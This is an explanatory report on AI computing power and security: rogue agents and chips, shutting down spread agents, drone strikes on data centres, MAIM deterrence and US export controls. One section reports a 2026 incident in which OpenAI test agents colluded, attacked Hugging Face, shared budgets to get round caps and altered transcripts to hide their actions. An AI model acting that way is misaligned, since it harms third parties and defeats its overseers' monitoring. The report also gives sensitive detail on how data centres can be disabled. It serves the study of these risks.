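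Some people who take the threat seriously still expect companies and governments to shut rogue agents out of most of the chip supply by selling and monitoring new chips more carefully after the first serious incidents. The agents would then have only old hardware, which would make up a shrinking share of the total. The world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, so a rogue population would have to grow just as fast to keep its share.

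Shutting rogue agents out of most of the supply is easier than keeping them below 10,000 H100-equivalents. Even if the five hyperscalers, which own 71% of the chips, screened every customer perfectly, other owners would still hold several million H100-equivalents. Smugglers took about 660,000 into China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls. Rogue agents would lack the wealthy buyers with data centres that those smugglers had, but 10,000 is less than 2% of the amount smuggled.

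The two sides therefore disagree more about what a small population of agents could achieve than about chips. Agents with 0.06% of the world's computing power could not compete with a large AI company at training models, and would fall behind as others improved. They could still rob thousands of badly defended organisations. To threaten a whole country, they would probably need much more capable models, or access to weapons or infrastructure that computing power alone does not provide.

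### Agents already on a developer's machines

A rogue agent inside an AI company already runs on one of the largest collections of chips in the world, so it doesn't need to earn money, rent chips or steal weights. Its activity also looks like the company's ordinary work.

The incident of July 2026 shows how much difference this makes. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working separately on a very hard hacking test. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

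OpenAI does not publish the size of its models. If they needed as much hardware as Kimi K3, 700 agents would fit on 35 copies of the model, which would take 1,120 H100s. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025, so nobody would have noticed the attack from OpenAI's total computing use alone.

Each agent had a limited computing budget, but when one of the agents that organised the others was running low, it passed its work to a new agent with more of its budget left. A cap on each agent therefore does little to restrain a group whose members can share their results. The developer also has to monitor what the agents pass to each other.

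None of the 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI, and investigators found only a handful that considered it. Some agents also hid what they had done by altering parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. There were so many records that the investigators relied on AI to read them, and the AI sometimes missed evidence or drew confident but wrong conclusions. Axios notes that the outside investigation covered only a small part of the episode.

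A few months earlier, METR had assessed this kind of danger in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about how they used agents internally. METR judged that these agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without the company's permission. The agents could complete some programming tasks that would take a person weeks, but did much worse when a task required strategy, stealth or predicting an opponent's behaviour.

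The great weakness of an agent on its developer's machines is that the developer can switch it off. Clymer and colleagues' scenario begins after an agent has escaped those machines and must find its own chips. The most dangerous path would be for agents to prepare on a developer's chips, then move copies elsewhere before anyone noticed. The best time to stop them is therefore while all the copies still depend on machines that one company controls.

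### Switching off an AI that has spread

Once copies of a model are running on many ordinary machines, no single owner can stop them all. If 10,000 H100s were in one building, an operator could cut the power. But the same chips could form 312 groups of 32, each able to hold the whole model and small enough to fit in four servers in an ordinary data centre.

If the authorities found and closed 90% of these 312 groups, about 31 would remain. If these doubled in number every month, there would be 312 again in a little over three months. The weights could also survive without any chips, because the 1.56-terabyte file fits on a common two-terabyte drive. Seizing the hardware would stop the agents, but anyone who kept a copy of the weights could restart the agents.

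However, spreading across many computers makes the agents weaker. Kimi K3 would need 65 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights, with fast connections between them. Agents on scattered home computers would have to use much smaller models, or run a large model with connections so slow that it would be almost useless. A strong rogue model therefore needs clusters of good chips, which are easier to detect than infected laptops.

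In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do on its own if a rogue AI had spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, but considers them better than the most drastic options wherever authorities know which machines to target.

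The most extreme of these options is to explode nuclear weapons in space, producing electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and metal cladding without windows can reduce it tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

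Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage but would be hard. The network cannot be switched off from one place, and most of the companies that run its main long-distance routes are outside the United States. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses might be easier to disable, because American organisations run 9 of its 12 groups of central servers. But most lookups would continue for about a day, because other computers keep copies of the records, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

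Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 busiest internet exchange points and the main undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private networks would still carry some of it. A shutdown would also leave every existing copy of the rogue AI running, and people would have to find those copies without the internet.

The third option is to send other AI systems after the rogue one. Some would spread across computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs, and others would find and delete it. Vermeer considers this highly speculative, but more likely to work than the other two options. A program that can enter and alter millions of computers would itself be dangerous if its makers lost control of it. Restrictions that keep it under control might make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

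Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, even in combination. This conclusion applies to the worst case, in which an AI can survive without human help and has already spread around the world. A smaller threat, such as a few hundred agents running frauds on rented servers, would be a matter for the police and cloud companies.

### Would the defenders' larger share of chips help?

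Vermeer sees one important advantage for the defending AI. A rogue AI would have to gather chips from many places and get past their owners' defences, while the defenders could give their own AI systems entire data centres.

If governments and companies devoted 1% of the chips running at the end of 2025 to countering the rogue agents, they would have 160,000 H100-equivalents, 16 times the agents' 10,000. With a model like Kimi K3, that would be enough to run about 100,000 agents of their own.

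But how much a 16-fold advantage in chips helps depends on the task. At the rate measured for Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, 16 times the tokens would carry a single attack only about seven steps further. The defenders would gain much more on tasks they could divide, such as checking thousands of networks for signs of intrusion. Even then, spreading 100,000 defending agents over 100,000 networks would leave one on each, while the attackers could send a hundred against any network they chose.

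Defenders also need to know where to look and have permission to act. A rented server in another country may belong to an innocent company, hold other customers' data and fall under a government that has not agreed to any search. More chips could help defenders analyse the evidence, but would not give them access to the server.

RAND's crisis exercises suggest that governments are poorly prepared for these decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions, held from spring 2025, with a total of 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts. The participants played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread worldwide.

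The participants first struggled to decide whom to blame. If China had carried out the attack, they wanted to prepare for a wider war, including over Taiwan, but if a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could not do both, but they found some measures that made sense in either case, including isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

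Many participants thought that the government could not respond effectively once the agents had spread so far. It had no quick way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model, and most of the people who could do so worked for private companies. It also had no detailed plan for finding and shutting down infected systems, and some participants doubted that it could trust its own communications.

The designers of the exercise assumed that the rogue agents had already spread, so the sessions provide no evidence about how likely that is. They are more useful for showing which problems a large stock of chips would not solve. Smith and colleagues report that participants in every session wanted a private channel to China, set up in advance, for discussing a rogue AI. Without one, a government that sent its own AI agents into Chinese computers to delete a rogue AI could appear to be attacking China.

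## Are the machines themselves targets, and can threatening them deter rivals?

Data centres became targets of war in 2026. On 1 March, soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A strike in Bahrain damaged a third. According to Georgia Tech, this was the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres during a war.

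These were general cloud sites, not AI supercomputers. But a supercomputer sits in the same kind of building and depends on the same kind of power and cooling, so the damage gives a fair idea of what a few drones could do to one.

### Amazon's losses in the Gulf

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones". According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), the zones of a region lie within 100 kilometres of each other, and when one data centre fails, others usually take over its work without customers noticing. This works well against a fire or a power cut, but less well against an enemy who hits several zones.

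In the Emirates, the drones crippled two of the region's three zones. Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, which reproduces Amazon's notices to customers, lists structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. At one site, emergency crews also shut down the backup generators while putting out a fire, according to MEA Tech Watch's *AWS Units in Bahrain, UAE Face Connectivity Issues Says Report*. The third zone kept running, but some of its services were impaired because they depended on the other two.

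In Bahrain, Amazon lost one zone in March and a second in April, and then the whole region stopped working. According to *Impaired Cluster Operations*, a notice from MongoDB, a database company with customers there, AWS said on 30 April that it expected recovery to take several months. On 21 July, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) noted that nobody could verify the claim that day, but Egypt Independent later reported that satellite images showed extensive damage.

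According to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), AWS announced on 15 September that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. It was still working on the other two Emirati zones and promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027. The July missiles may partly explain the permanent loss in Bahrain, although service there had already failed in April. By September, most customers were running again in other regions, using backups or data they had copied out.

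Accounts differ on when the first attack happened. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, puts the strikes in the Emirates before sunrise. But *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a log from the network company Alkira, puts the first fault at 4:51 a.m. US Pacific time, which was late afternoon in the Emirates. Some early reports may have confused the two time zones.

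The disagreement over Bahrain is more important. AWS said in March that a drone had struck close to its site, and RUSI attributes the damage to debris. But BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE* reports that the Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the site because Amazon supports the US military. An armed force has an obvious motive to claim that a lucky hit was planned, so the Guard's statement does not settle whether the strike was deliberate. AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain* reports that the Guard gave a different reason for the July missiles, calling them a response to American air strikes on Darkhovin, an unfinished Iranian nuclear power plant.

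### What Iran gained

RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran hit the Emirati sites on purpose. The drones can easily hit a building that size, and an Iranian news agency afterwards published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The Guard told state media that the attacks were meant to reveal how such sites supported enemy forces.

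But Iran probably didn't know whether the United States or Israel was using these particular buildings. RUSI analysts Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia think it more plausible that Iran wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, disrupt daily life, and warn the companies that supply America's armed forces.

The effect on those forces is unknown. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that they use AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude and did not disclose whether the attacks had affected it. A US Air Force contractor told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps classified and sensitive government work in the United States, although the Gulf sites might have held some contractors' data. If the contractor is right, the strikes did more harm to civilians making everyday purchases than to soldiers.

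This uncertainty also makes the strikes legally doubtful. Kubo Macak, an expert on the law of war quoted in Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*, says that a data centre is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military operations and destroying it brings a concrete military advantage. The attacker must also weigh that advantage against the harm to civilians. Cloud companies do not publish which customers use which building, and they can move work between buildings within minutes, so an attacker can rarely know enough to apply these tests.

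### Why a large AI site is easy to disable

Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, says data centres are vulnerable because they are big, they cannot move, and their systems depend on each other. Because of this dependence, an attacker can stop a site by damaging its power or cooling equipment, even if every server survives.

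Electricity usually reaches a large site through a few substations, where transformers lower the voltage. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and delivery can take two years or more. Colossus 2 gets power from gas turbines across a state border, so an attacker could shut it down without damaging the building that holds the chips.

Cooling failures act even faster. Suppose that a hall uses 100 megawatts and has 1,000 tonnes of water in its cooling loop. It takes about 4,200 joules to warm a kilogram of water by one degree, so if the cooling towers stop while the chips carry on, the water warms by

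10⁸ ÷ (10⁶ × 4,200) ≈ 0.024 degrees a second,

or ten degrees in seven minutes. The chips would have to shut down almost at once to protect themselves. The cooling units stand outdoors, because they have to release heat into the air. Epoch AI's researchers could count Horinger's on satellite images, so an enemy can find the most fragile part of a site in the same way.

Security guards, fences and cameras give no protection against drones, and two dozen cheap drones may be enough to get one past air defences as well. If the defenders have a 90% chance of shooting down each drone, independently of the others, at least one of 22 gets through about 90% of the time.

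Twenty-two drones cost $1.1 million at $50,000 each, a price towards the upper end of common estimates for a Shahed. A one-gigawatt AI site costs about $38 billion. A single drone that hit the main substation could leave the site idle for months, even though it would not destroy the whole site.

### Yandex's supercomputers

Ukraine came closer than Iran to attacking an enemy's AI supercomputers. In October 2026 its drones hit three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex in four days. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) reports that the first one hit, in Sasovo, housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers. Martin says all three machines were in the data centres that Ukraine hit. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that two of the sites shut down completely and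 the third was partly damaged. Ukraine then attacked data centres of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and of the social network VKontakte.

Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres, but not three. Payments, taxis, chatbots and navigation failed, and courts reportedly postponed hearings. Most experts expect repairs to take months, if not years.

The supercomputers run on Nvidia A100s, a generation older than the H100. An American company that lost a few thousand such chips could buy better ones, though this would take money and time. Russia cannot easily do so under sanctions, and Oleg Shakirov, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Antena 3, says that most of the other equipment also has to be imported at a time of high world demand. This scarcity makes the supercomputers more valuable targets, because losing them may deprive Russia of much of its capacity to train models.

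Martin expects Ukraine's attacks to have almost no effect on the global AI race, because Russia was already several years behind. The attacks also had little to do with AI. Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its own data centres, and a senior official familiar with the operation said Kyiv wanted to show that it could do the same.

One of those Russian strikes, on 23 September, destroyed the Kyiv data centre of the hosting company MiroHost. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Scientific American*, reports that only about one customer in twenty suffered, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Russia requires companies to keep data inside the country, which gives the state control over it but leaves all the copies within range of Ukrainian drones.

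### Losing one site and losing a share of the total

The damage from an attack depends on what the machines were doing. If the world's stock of AI chips has kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it now equals close to 50 million H100s, and Colossus 2 makes up about 2% of it. Losing that site would then reduce the number of AI agents the world could run by about 2%.

The company that used the site would suffer much more. Colossus 2 has about two-thirds as much computing power as OpenAI was using for all purposes at the end of 2025. A developer that lost that much would have to turn customers away or rent chips that others wanted, though it could rent them in small lots wherever it found them.

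Training, which needs linked chips, is more exposed. Take a run of 10²⁷ operations, which would last 26 days on Colossus 2, and suppose that an attack destroys the machine after 20. Developers regularly save the state of a run so that they can resume it after a fault. If a saved copy exists elsewhere, the work can continue on another site. On one with 500,000 H100-equivalents, the remaining six days of work would take

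6 × 1.11 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 13 days.

The attack would have delayed the model by about a week, plus the time needed to clear and set up the second site. If the attacker had also destroyed every saved copy, the developer would have had to start again, a delay of about 52 days.

Keeping a copy of a training run at another site is easy. For a model the size of Kimi K3, the run's full state takes up about 45 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can send to another city in an hour.

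A spare site is much harder to find. By Epoch AI's projections, the United States now has seven sites with more than half a million H100-equivalents each, but China's sites at Zhangbei and Horinger are far smaller. If Zhangbei burned down, the same training run would take almost a year at Horinger. A country with many large sites can keep training after losing one, so an enemy would have to hit several at about the same time to delay it for long.

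### Spreading out, digging in and shooting down

The Emirates are trying several kinds of protection at once. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* describes changes to G42's five-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE, the first part of the campus, and showed its location on a map. The location was not public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran attacked during the war.

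Four of Reuters' sources said the single 26-square-kilometre campus would now probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials are also considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, spare power and cooling systems, drone and missile interceptors, and drone-jamming equipment. They may put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Reuters could not establish what this would cost or how long it would take. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

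Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* points out that spreading a cluster out makes each hit less damaging but slows training, so the same budget buys less useful performance. Dispersal hardly slows AI agents, so the Emirates could spend less to disperse a system that serves ministries and companies than to disperse one meant for training frontier models.

Dispersal also makes air defence harder. Ten sites need ten sets of radars and interceptors, or each site has to manage with fewer. Russia has this problem on a much larger scale, since it has too few air defences to cover the whole country. Ukraine's allies are short of interceptors because the war with Iran has used up so many. Operators can protect generators and ventilation units with screens, or hang nets to hinder aerial reconnaissance, as Stokel-Walker describes. They usually need official permission to jam a drone or shoot it down, and some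 new drones are harder to detect because they send no radio signals.

Burying a large AI cluster seems the least practical way to protect it. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground takes three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and that a leading project would cost several hundred billion dollars in total. The operator would have to move a gigawatt of heat to the surface, where the cooling equipment would still be exposed, and could not easily add chips later. The owner might be years behind a competitor who had built above ground by the time the site opened.

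Hardening probably makes most sense for data that is small and irreplaceable, such as model weights, saved training runs and records. A few racks of storage in an old mine can hold it. The tens of thousands of chips needed to train the next model are harder to shelter, and insurance and a second site may protect their owner better than fortification.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe this vulnerability could keep the peace. Their argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. If one state tries to build it alone, its rivals are in danger whether the state loses control of the system, which would threaten everybody, or keeps control and uses it to dominate them. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a state that expects this has little reason to try.

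They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without suffering destruction in return. The argument has four premises:

1. Rivals can see a bid for dominance while there is still time to stop it.
2. They can sabotage it.
3. They would do so, despite the risks.
4. Each side knows all this about the other.

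Hendrycks and colleagues think that the premises already hold, more or less, between the United States and China. They describe a ladder of attacks, from mild to severe:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading AI developers' messages, spying on their devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, secretly spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Openly hacking data centres or power plants, deleting code |
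| Physical attack | Bombing data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

They expect hacking to be enough in most cases. An attacker could corrupt training data, interfere with the software that handles faulty chips, or disrupt the cooling. They think bombing is probably unnecessary, but that some leaders would consider it if everything else failed.

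To keep such a standoff stable, they want rivals to explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a war. They advise building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, and keeping AI chips away from extremists who might ignore the threat. They also want states to open their sites to inspection, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from one that serves customers.

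Hendrycks and colleagues would like countries to reach understandings against fortifying giant data centres, similar to the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defences. The two countries limited those defences because a country that could block a counterattack might be tempted to strike first. A data centre that nobody can sabotage would remove the threat on which the scheme relies, and even a rumour of one could alarm a rival.

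MAIM is modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which a state threatens to retaliate after an attack and everyone can see whether an attack has happened. Under MAIM, however, a state has to act first, in peacetime, based on a forecast of what a rival's AI will be able to do. Most of the objections to MAIM follow from this difference.

### Could rivals see the project in time?

Large sites are hard to hide, as Iran's map and Epoch AI's satellite studies show, but finding a site is much easier than learning what its chips are doing. Operators can use the same machine to answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next, and satellite images would look the same.

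Critics of MAIM add that a decisive project might not need a giant new site. Researchers can test better training methods on clusters of a few thousand chips, which look like any other data centre. A government could also spread the work over many buildings, or have AI systems improve their successors on machines it already has. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about this last possibility, which they call an intelligence recursion and which would produce little that anyone could photograph.

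They reply that spies can look inside, and that for most companies an unknown flaw in iPhones or in the workplace messaging program Slack would be enough. AI models are now good at finding such flaws, which supports their argument. But the same models help companies repair their software, and a serious government project would keep its staff off Slack.

Inspections would be more reliable than espionage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might one day read code and commands on site and reveal only whether the owner was following the rules, though they call this idea speculative. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to let inspectors in. That could work if spies already knew enough to make the threat believable, but a state with a well-hidden project would have little reason to agree.

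### Would sabotage stop it for long enough?

Physical damage to a data centre can last a long time, as it has for Amazon's customers in Bahrain. But an attacking state needs to stop the project, and the project can move elsewhere. In the example of the 10²⁷-operation run, destroying Colossus 2 delayed a well-prepared developer by only about a week. To delay an American project by many months, China would have to disable most of the large American sites, and an attack on that scale would be near the top of the ladder. The United States would need to hit fewer and weaker sites. So the threat is not equally strong on both sides, even though it is called "mutual".

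Secret sabotage avoids some of these problems. If hackers quietly spoil the data or the weights, they spoil the backups as well, and the developer may spend months looking for an ordinary bug. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even without sabotage, which helps hide the sabotage when it happens.

But sabotage cannot warn a rival who does not notice it, and a developer who blames a poor result on bad luck will just try again. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that each side only needs to know that the other is able and willing to attack, not to recognise every attack. Even so, a state would have to prove its ability, and if it revealed how it had got into its rival's computers, the rival would close that route. Missiles are easier to display because they still work after an enemy has seen them.

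Hackers who can alter a model's weights can often copy them too, and a state that has copied its rival's best model has less reason to destroy it. Stolen or backed-up weights would also survive the bombing of the machine that trained them. Sabotage is therefore most useful before training finishes. Afterwards, an attacker would have to target the chips needed to run the model, which may be spread over several countries.

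### Would a state take the risk?

A state deciding whether to sabotage a project has to compare uncertain harms. In a simple model, sabotage is worthwhile when

q × p × L > C,

where p is the chance that the project, left alone, ends in disaster for the state, L is the size of that disaster, q is the chance that sabotage prevents it, and C is the expected cost of the attack, including retaliation.

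Suppose q is 50%. A government that puts p at 10% should attack if the disaster would be more than 20 times as bad as the consequences of attacking. One that puts p at 0.1% should attack only if it would be more than 2,000 times as bad. Nobody knows the true value of p, and AI experts disagree about it by factors of this size, so two governments with the same interests and intelligence reports could reasonably make opposite choices.

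Hendrycks and colleagues cite two cases from the early nuclear age as evidence that states consider such attacks. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. These cases show how leaders may think when a rival is about to gain a terrible weapon, but both times the United States let its rival get the bomb rather than go to war.

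Fear of retaliation is the main reason for such caution. An attack on a data centre in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia would hit the home territory of a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on hacking partly to keep C low, and states tolerate a good deal of hacking without going to war. Building data centres in remote places would also lower C by sparing civilians. A lower C makes the threat more believable but also makes a mistaken attack more likely, because a nervous government would have less to lose from acting on weak evidence.

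### Where is the line?

Deterrence works best when both sides know what will trigger a response. An invasion is a clear trigger because an army crosses a border at a particular place and time, but AI improves gradually, and no single training run clearly marks the point where a useful product becomes a bid for dominance.

If a state sets its red line at a very large training run, its rival can improve a model in other ways, such as using better methods or more computing power when the model runs. If it sets the line at AI that automates AI research, it needs detailed knowledge of what happens inside the rival's companies. A vague line may still deter a cautious rival, who will stay well short of it. But a rival who doubts the threat may keep advancing in small steps, none of which seems serious enough to justify a war.

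The distinction between dangerous projects and ordinary services is also hard to apply to buildings. At least two of the Yandex sites both trained AI and served the public, so Ukraine could not hit the supercomputers without disrupting payments and deliveries. American developers also often use the same chips for research and for customers. Moving the most advanced training to separate, inspected sites would make the distinction clearer, but owners could no longer shift idle chips between training and serving customers.

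### The theory after the strikes of 2026

Events in the Gulf support the theory's claim that states have the means to attack data centres. A medium-sized power with cheap drones and some missiles put data centres belonging to one of the world's richest companies out of action for at least six months. It also found a much larger AI site whose location was not public.

The threat seems to have influenced investors and planners as well. The Emirates are redesigning their campus, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had still not signed a lease there in September. The company was expected to take a fifth of the capacity. The delay may also have commercial reasons, but the war has made insuring data centres in the Gulf more expensive, and in October Iran's security chief warned that they would be targets again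 if the fighting resumed.

None of this tested MAIM. Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and the sites it hit were not being used to build it. Iran was already at war when it attacked, so it had much less to lose than a country at peace would. The American AI programme continued at sites far beyond the range of Iranian drones, and Amazon kept to its plan to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on infrastructure.

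The exchange between Russia and Ukraine suggests that shared vulnerability may not produce restraint. Both countries had exposed data centres and drones that could reach the other's, yet Russia attacked and Ukraine answered within weeks. Egypt Independent describes a similar pattern in the Gulf, where the United States responded to Iran's strikes by attacking an Iranian data centre. Supporters of MAIM could reply that ordinary data centres are not valuable enough to deter anyone during a war, but that a superintelligence project would be. That may be true, but the wars of 2026 cannot confirm it.

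The wars have also made the proposed ban on fortification harder to achieve. The Emirates want underground halls and interceptors because Iranian drones have already hit their territory, and no government in that position will leave its most expensive buildings exposed to reassure a distant superpower. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a dispersed, partly buried and well-defended AI campus could unsettle a rival. China might not be able to tell whether the Emirates and their American partners were protecting the campus from Iran or from China.

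## Can rivals be kept short of computing power, and for how long?

A government can hold back a rival's AI by keeping chips out of its data centres instead of attacking them. The United States has tried this with China since October 2022. The policy slows China down, but AI methods improve so fast that even a tenfold advantage in chips probably gives a lead of little more than a year.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

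A thief can carry Kimi K3's model weights out of a building on a two-terabyte drive. But an eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so a cluster of 100,000 chips weighs about 1,600 tonnes, and customs officers can count the equipment when it arrives.

The chips also come from only dozens of advanced factories, as Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) note in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to be able to stop dangerous AI development. One of their plans is a worldwide pause in making new AI chips, which rival states could verify fairly easily because chip factories are large, expensive and fragile.

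A cut-off works quickly because most AI chips are new. If the world's computing power grows 2.6-fold in a year, chips from the past twelve months provide about 62% of it. A country that started level with its rival and then bought no more chips would have 38% of its rival's computing power after one year and 15% after two.

### American controls since 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, according to the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The Bureau also restricted equipment for making such chips.

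Chip designers soon worked around the limits. The 2022 rules defined a controlled chip partly by the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower links, which DeepSeek used for training. The Bureau dropped the link-speed test in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic but has fast memory, so it runs models well.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment and began to restrict high-bandwidth memory. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) imposed extra checks on chip factories and packaging companies after a chip made by TSMC turned up in a Huawei AI processor.

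In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much broader set of rules, the AI diffusion framework. The framework sorted countries into three tiers with different licence requirements, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. It also restricted the export of the weights of some closed models. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that Nvidia objected to controls on technology found in gaming PCs, and that a trade group warned the rules could discourage the use of American products.

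The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. This seems to have opened a gap. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted in Financial Express' *US closes loophole*, says Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could then buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. One anonymous industry source put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. Nvidia replied that a letter from the Commerce Department had already required it to get a licence for such sales. New guidance in 2026 closed the gap but let data centres keep using the chips they had.

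Meanwhile, the government had relaxed another part of the policy. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chip in return for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case decisions on export licences for chips up to about the H200's performance. The Federal Register text limits China to one chip for every two of the same type that go to American users. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) adds that China may not want the chips.

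| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| October 2023 | Tighter definition of a controlled chip |
| December 2024 | More equipment, and high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | Checks on chip factories; diffusion framework |
| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the framework |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 and similar chips |
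| November 2026 | Limits on rented computing power; formal repeal of the framework |

### Rented chips in other countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the US government's earlier advice that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology.

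A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts large rentals. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The limit also applies to companies from other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran.

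To get a chip's total processing performance, the Bureau multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 15,800. The limit is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about ten years on 760 H100s, but the same chips could hold 23 copies of Kimi K3. ByteDance has used 36,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia, which would be almost 50 times the limit of 760 H100s even if they were no faster than H100s.

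Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that data centres count as one when they share resources or balance work between them, so splitting a large order among such sites does not avoid the limit. But separate copies of a model need not share anything. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s at each of 20 unconnected data centres could run 420 copies in total, apparently without breaking the rule. The limit therefore hinders training a frontier model more than running agents.

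Suppliers have to find out who uses the data centres they sell to. If a data centre's operator won't tell them, the government presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already abroad. Operators that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, except those to American companies that report every month.

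Chips used only to recommend products or content are exempt. That could become a loophole, because the same chips could run agents and outsiders would find it hard to tell which they were being used for.

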